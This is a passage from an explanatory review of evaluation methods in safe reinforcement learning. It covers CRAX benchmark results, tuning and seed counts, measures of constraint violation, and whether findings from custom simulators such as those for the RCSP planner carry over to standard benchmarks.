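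Scores need care when compared across papers because tasks with the same name can differ. CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium both have a task called Point Goal, but the CRAX version has denser hazards and more goals inside a walled arena. On the easiest CRAX level, plain PPO has a cost of 100.4, more than twice its cost on level 1 in Safety-Gymnasium.

Results also depend on the length of training. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two new methods on Safety-Gymnasium's Point Goal. Neither met the cost limit after one million steps, but one did after three million, with an average cost of 23.3. Part of the difference between two published scores may also come from how parameters were chosen. According to OmniSafe's *Off-Policy Algorithms* page, OmniSafe uses one set of parameters for every task, while Stable-Baselines3, another popular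 library, has separate parameters for each.

### CRAX as an example of a full study

CRAX shows how much a full study involves. In three of its eight tasks, the Point robot moves among hazards while it visits goals, circles a fixed point or pushes a block. A humanoid has to run below a speed limit in one task and crouch below a height limit in another. In two of the remaining three tasks, a two-legged walker has to step over hazard zones and a two-jointed arm has to reach a target. The last task is Spider Lift.

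Each task has three difficulty levels. The levels mostly differ in a single setting, such as the humanoid's height limit, which falls from 1.30 m to 1.15 m and then to 1.00 m.

Tomilin and colleagues trained plain PPO and seven safe methods on all 24 versions of the tasks with ten seeds each, for a total of 1,920 training runs. Each run lasted 500 million steps, and they tested each final policy over 128 episodes. The table shows how often each method kept its average cost below 25, and how often it had the highest reward among the methods that stayed below that limit.

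| Method | How it treats cost | Best reward within limit (of 24) | Within limit (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ignores it | 2 | 3 |
| PPOCost | subtracts it from the reward | 1 | 12 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | adjusts a penalty weight as cost moves above or below the limit | 2 | 23 |
| PPOPID | adjusts the same weight with a controller that dampens its swings | 1 | 19 |
| PPOSauté | tells the policy how much of its cost allowance is left | 1 | 6 |
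| P3O | raises a penalty while cost is above the limit | 8 | 17 |
| FOCOPS | keeps policy updates small while bounding expected cost | 6 | 20 |
| CRPO | switches between raising reward and lowering cost | 3 | 14 |

No method was best overall. P3O won the most versions but broke the limit in seven of the 24. PPO-Lagrangian broke it only once but won two versions. FOCOPS won five of the nine versions in which the Point robot moves among hazards, so a study confined to navigation would have made it look like the best method. But on the easiest level of the walker task, FOCOPS earned a reward of 877, compared with 9,137 for P3O.

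A component can also help on one task and not on another. Agents trained on the easier levels first did better on the hardest levels of the walker and humanoid height tasks, but not on Point Goal. A researcher who tested only on Point Goal would have missed this benefit.

The individual scores show how fragile a count of wins can be. On the easiest version of Point Goal, FOCOPS had the highest reward, 37.2, but its average cost of 25.1 was just over the limit. PPO-Lagrangian won instead, with a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. On the hardest version of Spider Lift, P3O won with a reward of only 0.1, because none of the methods that met the cost limit had learned to walk.

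Plain PPO won twice, as often as PPO-Lagrangian, even though it ignores cost. In those two versions, the agent with the highest reward happened to stay within the limit, so they are weak tests of how well a method handles a constraint. A study can find such cases by including an unconstrained baseline.

All of these agents received measurements such as joint positions and range-sensor readings. Tomilin and colleagues also tested agents that received camera images instead. On five of the eight tasks, none of the four methods, including plain PPO, learned a useful policy from images. On the other three, the agents earned less reward and had more trouble staying within the limit.

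The main CRAX evaluation took two weeks on a single H100, a high-end graphics processor. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that an equivalent study on Safety-Gymnasium would take close to a year on the same machine. CRAX is faster because it simulates thousands of copies of a task at once. At its peak it ran 25 to 180 times as many steps per second as Safety-Gymnasium, depending on the task. Safety-Gymnasium was faster when only a few copies ran in parallel. The physics engine behind CRAX also can't yet simulate some types of collision.

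### How tuning can reverse a ranking

The block-pushing task described earlier, where changing PPO's clip setting reversed a ranking, was CRAX's Point Push. Tomilin and colleagues tried other settings on the same task, and one of them also reversed the ranking. The entropy coefficient rewards a policy for keeping its actions somewhat random, which encourages exploration. These are the average rewards on the easiest level:

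| Setting | PPO-Lagrangian | PPOPID | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 25.3 | 31.4 | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| Clip 0.1 instead of 0.3 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 82.1 | does not use it |
| Entropy coefficient 0.02 instead of 0.005 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 74.5 | 29.3 |

Giving every method the same settings isn't neutral, because the ranking can depend on which settings are chosen. FOCOPS is well ahead with an entropy coefficient of 0.005 but far behind with 0.02. The original settings came from another library, whose developers had tuned them for walking and running tasks without constraints.

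The table of wins above uses those original settings. FOCOPS won all three levels of Point Push in that table, though better tuning of its rivals might have changed that. Better tuning would also have helped FOCOPS. In a separate set of longer runs, lowering a parameter that controls how far its policy can move in one update raised its reward from 52.8 to 71.2.

These comparisons used only three seeds per setting, and repeated runs with the original settings gave noticeably different averages. P3O, for instance, scored 34.0 after 300 million steps and 47.9 in the longer runs. But chance is unlikely to explain why lowering the clip raised the rewards of three algorithms by about 50 points each.

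Cost stayed between 24.2 and 25.9 in every cell of the table because these methods adjust themselves until cost is close to the limit. Poor tuning therefore lowered reward rather than raising cost. A reader who checked only whether the baselines met the cost limit would have had no reason to suspect poor tuning.

In a sound study, researchers tune each baseline as much as the new method and report how many settings they tried. Tuning eight methods on eight tasks, with five settings per method and three seeds per setting, takes 960 runs before the main comparison begins.

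### Ten seeds or a hundred

Tomilin and colleagues chose ten seeds after training every method with 20 seeds on the easiest level of all eight tasks. They calculated the 95 per cent confidence interval around each average score and expressed half its width as a percentage of the average. This half-width was about 90 per cent with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. For a method with an average reward of 50, the intervals would run from about 5 to 95, 30 to 70 and 39 to 61. Adding seeds beyond five narrowed the intervals only slowly.

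With ten seeds, the interval's half-width was about 5 per cent on Point Goal but still around 30 per cent on Point Push, Spider Lift and the walker task. On Point Push and the arm task, the first three runs happened to agree, so the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, and a reader who saw only the three-seed results would have had no way to tell.

Jordan and colleagues asked how many seeds researchers need before they can trust a confidence interval. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times in each of 14 small, classic environments, such as balancing a pole on a cart and crossing a grid. The total of more than 37 million runs let them treat the results as ground truth.

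They then mimicked smaller studies by drawing random samples of between 10 and 1,000 runs per pair. For each sample, they calculated every algorithm's overall score across the environments, with a 95 per cent confidence interval, and checked whether the intervals contained the true scores. They repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size.

They computed their intervals with the bootstrap, a common method that draws many new samples from the observed results, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the score varies between them. With few seeds, bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow. The intervals should fail in no more than 5 per cent of trials, and reaching that standard took about 10, 50 or 100 seeds, depending on how they weighted the environments and normalised the scores. They advise against relying on bootstrap intervals from fewer than 100 seeds for general benchmarks.

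The weighting that needed only 10 seeds was designed so that no algorithm could come first merely because the weights suited it. Its intervals were reliable with so few seeds because they were very wide, too wide to separate the algorithms. Finding the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of seeds unless it was clearly better than the rest.

The advice to use ten seeds and the advice to use a hundred are based on different criteria. Tomilin and colleagues measured when an extra seed stops narrowing the interval by much for one method on one task, but a narrow interval can still miss the true score. Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to contain the true scores at the same time and to be narrow enough to rank the algorithms.

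The number of seeds needed also depends on the size of the difference between methods. Suppose two methods' rewards each have a standard deviation of 10 points across seeds. Ten seeds per method are plenty to detect a true difference of 20 points, but detecting a difference of 4 points takes about 100 per method.

With a hundred seeds, the CRAX evaluation would take about 20 weeks instead of two, and the Safety-Gymnasium equivalent would take nearly ten years. The threshold of a hundred comes from small problems without a safety cost, so safe reinforcement learning may need a different number. Agents often fail to learn CRAX's harder tasks, so there is no obvious reason to expect that number to be much lower.

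Jordan and colleagues note that highly cited papers often use only one, three or five seeds. They also surveyed 144 reinforcement learning papers from NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference, excluding mainly theoretical work. Of these, 131 (91 per cent) compared methods on benchmarks and 73 included ablations. Only 51 (35 per cent) ran experiments to find out how a method works, as Jordan and colleagues did in four rooms. Most of the field's evidence therefore comes from benchmark comparisons, which few groups have the resources to run reliably.

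### Judging reward and cost together

Reward and cost mean little separately. A robot that never moves has no cost in most navigation tasks, and plain PPO, which ignores cost, often has the highest reward.

A simple rule is to check the cost limit first and then compare reward among the methods that meet it. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* uses this rule, as does CRAX's count of wins. The rule follows from the definition of a CMDP, but with a limit of 25, it treats a cost of 25.1 as a failure and 24.9 as a success. Methods that push their cost right up to the limit will often pass or fail by chance.

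*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) points out that the task determines whether a little more cost is acceptable in return for more reward. It also counts the goals that an agent reaches safely. This count remains comparable when the environment changes, while the reward may change just because the safe route is longer.

Another option is to compare safety at equal reward, so that an agent can't look safer just by achieving less. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) does this for an agent that balances a pole on a cart. It groups results by return and then compares how far, on average, the pole leans beyond a safety margin.

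Researchers can also vary the limit. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it. Results at the customary limit of 25 therefore don't show how a method would perform under a stricter one.

### Cost during training

Two methods can finish with the same reward and cost after very different training. This matters most when a robot learns in the physical world, where unsafe steps can cause damage. Even in simulation, if the cost swings widely during training, the result depends on when training stops.

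Tomilin and colleagues measure the average overshoot during training as a fraction of the limit $d$:

$$\text{CumViol}=\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\bigl(\hat C(t)-d,\,0\bigr)\,dt$$

Here $\hat C(t)$ is the cost per episode after $t$ training steps, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$. Suppose an agent's cost is 50 for the first half of training and 20 for the second half, with a limit of 25. It exceeds the limit by 25 for half the time, so the measure is 0.5. Staying 5 below the limit in the second half doesn't offset the earlier excess.

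They compared four methods in this way on the easiest levels. P3O learned fastest on average but had the largest overshoot on every task except the circling one. In the humanoid speed task, its average overshoot was larger than the limit itself. PPO-Lagrangian and PPOPID also exceeded the limit on this task during training. All of them met it at the end, so a table of final scores would not have shown the difference.

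Other papers measure training cost differently. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports the share of all training episodes whose cost exceeds the limit, and by how much they exceed it on average. *CSPO* (2026) averages cost over each training epoch and excludes the first 30 per cent of training. An agent that behaves dangerously only early in training would do badly on the first measure and well on the second, so violation rates from the two papers aren't comparable.

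Data cleaning can also hide bad episodes. OmniSafe's *Case Study* page compares the extremes of cost during training and finds that PPO-Lagrangian's are larger than those of several alternatives. But its authors removed data points more than three standard deviations from the mean before plotting. Removing outliers is a common way to tidy a graph, but in a safety study they may be the most important points.

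### One long violation or many short ones

Summed cost doesn't distinguish between one long violation and many brief ones. A robot that sits in a hazard for 24 steps has the same total as one that clips the edges of hazards 12 times for two steps each, and both meet a limit of 25.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, proposed a measure that separates these cases during training, called expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. For each episode, take the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost, and call its length $L(\tau)$. EMCC is the average of this length over episodes:

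$$\text{EMCC}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[L(\tau)\right]$$

If a robot's longest runs in four episodes are 24, 0, 2 and 6 steps, the estimate is 8. The following invented episodes show what the measure detects and misses.

| Episode | Total cost | Longest run | Separate violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: crosses a hazard once, for 24 steps | 24 | 24 | 1 |
| B: clips hazards 12 times, for 2 steps each | 24 | 2 | 12 |
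| C: clips a hazard once, for 2 steps | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| D: like A, but with one safe step in the middle | 24 | 12 | 2 |

The longest run separates A from B, which have the same total. But it gives B and C the same value, although B has 12 times as many violations, so researchers should report it alongside the total. A single safe step also halves the longest run between A and D, although the two episodes are almost equally dangerous. Because the longest run is counted in time steps, it also changes if the simulator uses a shorter step.

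Whether one long violation is worse than several short ones depends on the hazard. If the forbidden patch is a hot surface that damages the robot gradually, 24 steps in a row are much worse than 12 brief touches with time to cool down between them. If the hazards represent people, each touch is a separate collision, and 12 are worse than one. A low EMCC would therefore be reassuring for the hot surface but misleading when the hazards are people.

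Later work has measured the length and severity of violations in other ways. *CSPO* measures how long an algorithm takes to return to the limit after breaking it, but counts this time in training epochs. This measure therefore describes how stable training is, not how long a robot stays in a hazard.

*A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to the concern behind EMCC. Its agents choose treatments for simulated patients, whose blood lactate should stay below 4.0 mmol/L. For each policy, it reports the percentage of time below the threshold, the total time at or above it, the highest lactate level, and the excess above the threshold summed over time.

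Suppose one patient spends six hours at 4.5 and another spends one hour at 7.0. Both accumulate the same excess, 0.5 × 6 = 3 and 3.0 × 1 = 3, but the first patient is above the threshold for six times as long, and the second reaches a much higher peak. Measuring in hours rather than steps makes the results independent of how often the agent acts. But because the benchmark adds up all the time above the threshold, it doesn't distinguish one six-hour episode from six separate hours, whereas EMCC does.

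## Do findings from a custom simulator carry over to a standard benchmark?

Findings from a custom simulator often carry over only in part. In the few published comparisons, large effects mostly kept their direction, but their size changed, and a lead over other methods could disappear. Most of these comparisons measured reward or success, so there is less evidence about safety cost.

### What it means for a finding to carry over

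Let $J(m,e)$ be the average score of method $m$ in environment $e$, such as the percentage of episodes in which a robot reaches its goal without a collision. If $m$ contains a certain component and $m'$ is the same method without it, the component's effect in $e$ is

$$\Delta(e)=J(m,e)-J(m',e)$$

An ablation in a custom simulator estimates $\Delta$ for that simulator only. Researchers may hope that $\Delta$ has the same sign in a benchmark (the component still helps), that it has the same size, or that the method keeps its rank among other methods.

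Any of these hopes can fail if the component's effect depends on the environment. Suppose we compare method A, which compensates for action delay, with method B. The following success rates are invented.

| Environment | A without compensation | A with compensation | B | Δ | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom simulator | 60% | 90% | 80% | +30 | +10 |
| Benchmark 1 | 85% | 90% | 88% | +5 | +2 |
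| Benchmark 2 | 60% | 80% | 92% | +20 | −12 |
| Benchmark 3 | 88% | 84% | 78% | −4 | +6 |

Benchmark 1 has a shorter delay, so compensation still helps, but there is less delay to compensate for. In benchmark 2, compensation adds 20 points, but success depends mostly on following a path accurately, which B does better. Benchmark 3 has an irregular delay that A predicts wrongly, so compensation makes performance worse. A still beats B there, so a researcher who looked only at the ranking would miss this.

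Any interaction changes the size of the effect. It changes the sign only if it outweighs the original effect, so large effects are less likely to change sign than small ones. The ranking depends on A's lead over B, which was originally only 10 points, so B can overtake A even if the component works as well as before.

Effect sizes can be compared only on a common scale, and rewards from different environments rarely share one. One option is the proportion of failures that the component prevents. In the example, compensation prevents 75 per cent of failures in the custom simulator and 33 per cent in benchmark 1. The choice of outcome also matters, because in methods that settle near the cost limit, such as PPO-Lagrangian, the component's effect will appear mainly in the reward.

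Sampling error makes interactions hard to detect. If each estimate of $\Delta$ has a standard error of 5 points, the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 7, so an apparent fall from 30 to 18 could be due to chance. For the same reason, an effect may be real even if a small benchmark test can't distinguish it from zero.

### A planner tested on its inventors' tasks and on a public benchmark

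Han and Zhu (2026) tested a navigation method, Risk-Sensitive Conjectural Scenario Planning (RCSP), on their own tasks and then on a public benchmark, where the comparison with rival methods gave the opposite result. RCSP is a planner that calculates each command from predictions. It is never trained, so its results vary between episodes but not between training runs.

RCSP addresses one failure, in which a robot enters a clear doorway and a moving obstacle then blocks it. By the time a short-range safety check detects the danger, the robot may only be able to brake, oscillate or collide.

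To avoid this, RCSP keeps a small set of models of how nearby obstacles might move, such as standing still, keeping a constant velocity or giving way. Each model has a weight, which rises when the model predicts the latest observation well. RCSP samples $N$ possible futures according to these weights and simulates every candidate velocity command $u$ in each of them. It then scores the command:

$$S(u)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}R^{(i)}(u)-\lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}\bigl(G^{(1)}(u),\dots,G^{(N)}(u)\bigr)$$

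$R^{(i)}(u)$ is the robot's progress towards the goal in future $i$, and $G^{(i)}(u)$ is the risk, which is higher the closer the robot comes to an obstacle. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the balance between progress and risk. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the risks.

Suppose the doorway stays open in 18 of 20 sampled futures, each with a risk of 0, and closes in the other two, each with a risk of 1. The mean risk is 0.1, but with $\alpha=0.1$ the CVaR averages the two worst futures and equals 1. RCSP is therefore much less likely to enter the doorway than a planner that uses the mean. Han and Zhu rejected using the single worst future because one outlier could make the robot stop or take a needless detour.

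A fixed safety filter then simulates the chosen command briefly, using the obstacles' current velocities. If the robot would come too close to an obstacle or lose clearance too fast, the filter selects another command.

Han and Zhu's custom tasks are two bottlenecks with moving obstacles, simulated in MuJoCo. The robot drives on a flat floor with one command for forward speed and one for turning, so its motion is planar even though a physics engine computes it. The simulation includes latency and actuator noise. They ran each method on the same 30 random seeds in each task, or 60 episodes per method.

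Two of the comparison methods were DWA, which repeatedly picks the best velocity the robot can reach within a short time, and TEB, which continually adjusts a planned path and its timing. In the MuJoCo tasks, Han and Zhu used stand-ins modeled on these planners. They used the maintained versions in the public benchmark, DynaBARN, where a simulated wheeled robot called Jackal crosses areas with moving obstacles.

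| Method | Success, MuJoCo tasks | Official success, DynaBARN | Ended within 0.45 m of goal, DynaBARN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RCSP | 100% | 80.0% | 100% |
| RCSP with fixed weights | 100% | 63.3% | 96.7% |
| RCSP without the filter | 18.3% | 56.7% | 73.3% |
| MPC-CBF, which enforces local safety constraints | 3.3% | 0% | 0% |
| DWA (stand-in, then maintained) | 0% | 96.7% | 30.0% |
| TEB (stand-in, then maintained) | 0% | 93.3% | 26.7% |

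On the custom tasks, RCSP succeeded in every episode and the DWA stand-in succeeded in none. The ranking reversed on DynaBARN, where DWA succeeded in 96.7 per cent of episodes and RCSP in 80 per cent.

### Why the lead reversed

One explanation is that Han and Zhu built the MuJoCo tasks around the failure that RCSP prevents, which exaggerates how often it occurs. On DynaBARN, DWA failed only 3.3 per cent of the time, so foreseeing every closing passage could have raised its success rate by at most 3.3 percentage points. Han and Zhu think that success there depends more on accurate path tracking and on how well the software works with the robot.

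Another possible explanation is that the stand-ins were weaker than the real planners. DWA went from no successes to nearly complete success, but both the environment and the implementation changed, so their effects can't be separated without running the maintained DWA in the MuJoCo tasks or the stand-in on DynaBARN. One of the MuJoCo tasks was modelled on DynaBARN, yet the stand-in failed in all 30 episodes, so either that task is much harder than DynaBARN or the stand-in is much worse than the maintained DWA.

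In a third experiment, Han and Zhu tested the official controllers of Nav2, a standard navigation package, on near-miss tasks in another simulator, Gazebo. The controllers succeeded in between 33 and 53 per cent of episodes, so even well-maintained software often fails when obstacles are likely to close in. This gives some support to the first explanation. But the controllers didn't fail every time, so it would be surprising if the maintained DWA had scored zero in the MuJoCo tasks.

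Adding RCSP's filter to Nav2 raised success to 96.7 per cent. This combination did not include the scenario planner, so the result is evidence only for the filter. Episodes took longer, averaging about 32 seconds, compared with 18 for the best official controller.

The two sets of results also define success differently. DynaBARN's official result is the status that the robot's navigation software reports, and by that measure DWA succeeded in 96.7 per cent of episodes. Judged by final position, RCSP would still be far ahead, because it finished within 0.45 m of the goal in every episode, while DWA did so in only 30 per cent.

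Final position is a poor measure of safety, however. RCSP's own monitor recorded a collision in 20 per cent of DynaBARN episodes, the same proportion that officially failed. For the version with fixed weights, both figures were 36.7 per cent. This suggests that the failures were the episodes with collisions, and the robot often reached the goal anyway. The official logs contain no comparable collision data for DWA and TEB, so the benchmark can't show whether RCSP was safer than either, which is the comparison that matters most for a safety method.

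These explanations are compatible, and the Gazebo results suggest that the choice of tasks accounts for much of the reversal. In any case, RCSP's lead in the MuJoCo tasks was not a reliable guide to its performance against mature planners on a public benchmark.

### RCSP's own variants

The order of RCSP's variants carried over to DynaBARN better than RCSP's lead did. In the MuJoCo tasks, the full method and the fixed-weight version tied for first, followed by the version without the filter and then MPC-CBF. The order on DynaBARN was the same, except that the full method ranked above the fixed-weight version.

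One would expect this if much of the reversal came from path tracking and software. The variants share most of their code and connect to the robot in the same way, so a weakness in either lowers all their scores and partly cancels out when researchers compare them. It does not cancel out in this way when they compare RCSP with DWA.

The size of the effect differed greatly, though. Removing the filter lowered the success rate by 82 percentage points in the MuJoCo tasks and by 23 on DynaBARN. The ranking of the versions was also less consistent for collisions. In the MuJoCo tasks, the version without the filter had a collision in 47 per cent of episodes and the version with fixed weights had none, but on DynaBARN the version without the filter had slightly fewer collisions.

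The evidence is weakest for RCSP's most distinctive component, updating weights as new observations arrive. In the MuJoCo tasks, RCSP succeeded every time with or without updating, so any benefit to the success rate could only have appeared on harder tasks, where one version might have failed more often than the other.

On DynaBARN, the full method succeeded in 24 of 30 worlds and the version with fixed weights in 19. The difference is 16.7 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −3.3 to 36.7. The data are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or a small disadvantage. If the true difference is 16.7 points and the results vary as much as they did here, an experiment would need about 90 worlds for an 80 per cent chance that the confidence interval excludes zero.

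The full method's higher score on DynaBARN may have had little to do with updating the weights. Han and Zhu report that the weights there stayed spread across the motion models instead of concentrating on a few. They also describe the full method as using an expanded set of models on this benchmark.

The DynaBARN comparison also did not test the use of CVaR separately. It omitted the version that used mean risk but kept the filter, so it provides no evidence on whether concentrating on the worst futures helps. In the MuJoCo tasks, that version succeeded in 98.3 per cent of episodes, one episode fewer than the full method.

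### Repeating the Rainbow study in small environments

*Revisiting Rainbow* (Obando-Ceron and Castro, 2020) compared small environments with a large benchmark more systematically, to see whether a well-known ablation study would have led to the same conclusions on tasks that require less compute.

In the original 2018 study, Hessel and colleagues started with DQN, an algorithm that trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action. They added six improvements and called the combination Rainbow. One of the improvements, distributional reinforcement learning, estimates the whole distribution of possible returns rather than just the average. They tested Rainbow on 57 Atari games. Training takes about five days per game on one graphics processor, so five runs of a single agent on every game take about 1,425 processor-days, not counting tuning.

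Obando-Ceron and Castro added each component to DQN separately and removed each one from the full Rainbow agent. They tested the resulting agents on four classic tasks, such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and on MinAtar, which contains miniature versions of five Atari games. The slowest classic task took less than two hours per run on an ordinary processor, and a MinAtar game took 12 to 14 hours on a graphics processor. They used ten runs per agent on MinAtar but 100 on the classic tasks, where ten had given wide and inconclusive confidence intervals.

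The main conclusion carried over, as combining all the components again gave the best agent overall. Hessel and colleagues had also found distributional learning beneficial on the full Atari games, but here it could reduce performance when added to DQN, as it did on the classic task Acrobot and the MinAtar game Freeway. Removing it from Rainbow sometimes improved performance.

For Rainbow, the overall result held but the effect of one component changed sign, which is almost the reverse of what happened with RCSP. However, Rainbow was compared with DQN, the algorithm it extends, whereas RCSP was compared with separate planners that had strengths of their own. Rainbow's advantage also came from six components together, so one of them could fail without changing the outcome.

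The effect of distributional learning also differed between the small tasks. It seemed necessary for good performance on the landing task but hurt performance on Acrobot. The small tasks alone would therefore have given a researcher reason to doubt that its effect was the same everywhere.

Training agents for less time on the same benchmark can change the ranking of methods as much as switching to another benchmark. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (2026) reports that dueling, a simpler method, outperformed three distributional methods when agents had only limited interaction with their environment. The paper concludes that a major line of research over five years had reached incorrect conclusions.

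Obando-Ceron and Castro also tested a finding from their small environments on 60 Atari games. DQN normally trains with the Huber loss, which gives large errors less weight than squared error does. In all the small environments, squared error worked much better. On Atari, squared error with a newer optimiser, Adam, clearly beat the original combination of the Huber loss and the optimiser RMSProp. With RMSProp, the Huber loss tended to do better than squared error.

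This is stronger evidence than the rest of the study because the experiments in small environments came first. When Obando-Ceron and Castro repeated the Rainbow ablations, they already knew the Atari results. They acknowledge that revisiting a finding is much easier than discovering it.

### Making the same change in simple and complex environments

The Rainbow study changed the algorithm and compared the effects across environments. Researchers can also change one property of the environment, such as a delay, in both a simple and a complex world. *MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) provides simple worlds for this purpose and software that adds some of the same difficulties to Atari and MuJoCo tasks. A run of DQN took about 35 seconds on one laptop core in a simple world and four processor-days on Atari.

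One of the simple worlds resembles the navigation tasks in safe reinforcement learning. An agent moves a rigid body to a target, and its reward at each step is how much closer the body got to the target. Rajan and colleagues varied how long the agent holds each action. Performance peaked at an intermediate duration.

The same pattern appeared in HalfCheetah, a MuJoCo task in which a two-legged simulated animal runs. The standard setting was not the best one, and adjusting it doubled performance in some cases. The finding that there is a best value carried over from the simple world, but the choice of value mattered more in HalfCheetah.

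When Rajan and colleagues delayed rewards, the trends in simple and complex environments were again similar, although the complex ones gave noisier results. They conclude that only high-level insights transfer. They warn against choosing settings for complex tasks in simple environments, which they expect to be worse at revealing small differences between agents. Someone who finds in a point-mass world that a filter should allow for delay has reason to test that idea elsewhere, but not to assume that the best safety margin will be the same.

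### How well rankings agree across tasks

Recent large studies make it possible to measure how far rankings agree. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, compared ten algorithms that learn from recorded data without acting in the environment. They tuned each algorithm separately for each dataset. Their measure of agreement was Kendall's $\tau$:

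$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of algorithms, $C$ is the number of pairs that two rankings place in the same order, and $D$ is the number they place in opposite orders. Identical rankings have $\tau=1$, reversed rankings have $\tau=-1$, and unrelated rankings average 0. Ten algorithms form 45 pairs, so a $\tau$ of 0.6 means that 36 pairs are in the same order in both rankings and nine are in opposite orders.

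They divided 57 continuous-control datasets into five groups by the source of the recordings, such as people, trained agents or hand-written controllers. The rankings from two groups had an average $\tau$ of about 0.17. Random groups of the same sizes reached only about 0.26, or agreement on roughly 28 of 45 pairs, compared with 22 or 23 by chance. Most of the groups contained between four and eight datasets, so a ranking based on a few tasks poorly predicted the ranking on a few others.

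Results from larger sets of tasks were more reliable. Omi and colleagues drew random subsets of 57 datasets and checked whether the best algorithm on each subset was also the best on all 57. The winner differed in 24.7 per cent of subsets of ten, 20.8 per cent of subsets of 15 and 15.5 per cent of subsets of 20. The strongest algorithms often had similar overall scores, so some of these differences were between algorithms that performed almost equally well.

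Their results for PointMaze, in which an agent moves through a two-dimensional maze, are especially relevant to researchers who rely on navigation worlds. BCQ, which avoids actions unlike those in the recordings, performed best in PointMaze but poorly on Atari. ACT, which imitates recorded behaviour in short sequences of actions, performed best across all the continuous-control datasets. A team that tested only on mazes would therefore have recommended the wrong algorithm for most other purposes.

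Even tasks from the same suite can rank agents differently. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) used published scores for eight agents on 57 Atari games. In 15 of the games, the ranking differed from the overall ranking on at least eight of the 28 pairs of agents. A researcher who checks a result on one randomly chosen game has about a one-in-four chance of picking one of these 15.

None of this work measured safety cost, and learning from recordings differs from learning by trial and error. However, rankings also changed between tasks in the CRAX results, where FOCOPS did best on navigation but badly on the walker task. Matching rankings is also a demanding test, because two environments can disagree about which of ten algorithms is best and still agree that a particular component helps.

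### When findings are more likely to carry over

A finding is more likely to carry over if the same mechanism is at work in both environments. RCSP's planner helps when a passage is about to close, so predicting any benefit in a benchmark requires knowing how often that happens there. In a Safety-Gymnasium task with little hidden information, for instance, a filter did equally well with and without scenario planning. In *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues (2019) similarly assume that the old and new environments have many unsafe actions in common when they reuse what an agent has learned about those actions. They demonstrate the reuse only in a simple discrete world.

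Researchers can check whether a benchmark exercises a delay-compensating filter by measuring the delay in the benchmark and the distance at which the robot starts to brake. If the robot brakes earlier with the filter but collides just as often, the filter works and something else is causing the collisions. If it doesn't brake earlier, the benchmark never exercised the filter, and the result is little evidence of whether the original finding was right.

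A finding is also more likely to carry over if the effect persisted across a wide range of the custom simulator's settings, because it has then already held in many different environments. An effect that appears only at a delay of 0.2 s and one level of sensor noise probably depends on details that the benchmark won't share.

An effect that varies can also carry over if it varies predictably. Suppose that in the simulator, delay compensation raises the success rate by 30 points at a delay of 0.2 s, by 12 points at 0.1 s and not at all when there is no delay. A researcher would then expect no benefit on a benchmark without delay, and finding none would support the original explanation. A researcher who had tested only the 0.2 s delay would wrongly conclude from the same result that the finding had failed to carry over.

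Finally, the baselines have to be equally strong in the custom simulator and the standard benchmark. When Omi and colleagues tuned published algorithms, the ranking changed, and IQL overtook BCQ across the 49 datasets they compared. Before they averaged the best quarter of settings for each algorithm, scores varied more between settings than between random seeds in 92 per cent of algorithm and dataset combinations. Running more seeds would not have corrected for a badly tuned baseline.

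In an ablation, the baseline is the method without the component, and it needs its own tuning. Without a filter, for example, a policy may need a higher cost penalty to avoid hazards. If researchers tune that penalty in the custom simulator but leave it at its default on the benchmark, the filter will appear to help more on the benchmark, even if its true effect is the same in both.

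## How should a short benchmark check be run and read?

A short benchmark check should test one stated claim on one or two unmodified standard tasks. Researchers should train each method several times and report every run. The result is preliminary evidence about whether a finding extends beyond the simulator it came from. A short check can't establish a ranking of methods, and it provides little evidence about rare failures.

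Jordan and colleagues, who showed how much computation a reliable ranking takes, suggest a smaller role for benchmarks. Researchers would first run controlled experiments to learn how an algorithm works, then use benchmarks as "sanity or scaling checks" to see whether the same ideas work elsewhere. These checks can be less rigorous than a full study because researchers use them to support much weaker claims. Jordan and colleagues still want researchers to show both where an algorithm does well and where it fails, so that others know when to use it.

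*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes demonstrations, which show what a system can do, from scientific studies, which test falsifiable hypotheses and control for other explanations. It considers both useful but warns against confusing them. A short benchmark check that only shows a method working on a well-known task is a demonstration, but it becomes a small scientific study if the researchers decide beforehand what result would count against their claim.

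### Writing down the claim and choosing the tasks

Suppose a team has built a safety filter that predicts where moving obstacles will be. In its own simulator, the team removed the prediction, so that the filter treated every obstacle as stationary. Cost rose when obstacles moved and did not change when they stood still. The team wants to check this finding in Safety-Gymnasium, and it writes down its decisions before training any agents.

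| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Predicting motion lowers cost and reduces reward by no more than a tenth |
| Task where prediction should matter | Point Button, level 1, which has moving obstacles |
| Task where it should not | Point Goal, level 1, where the hazards stand still |
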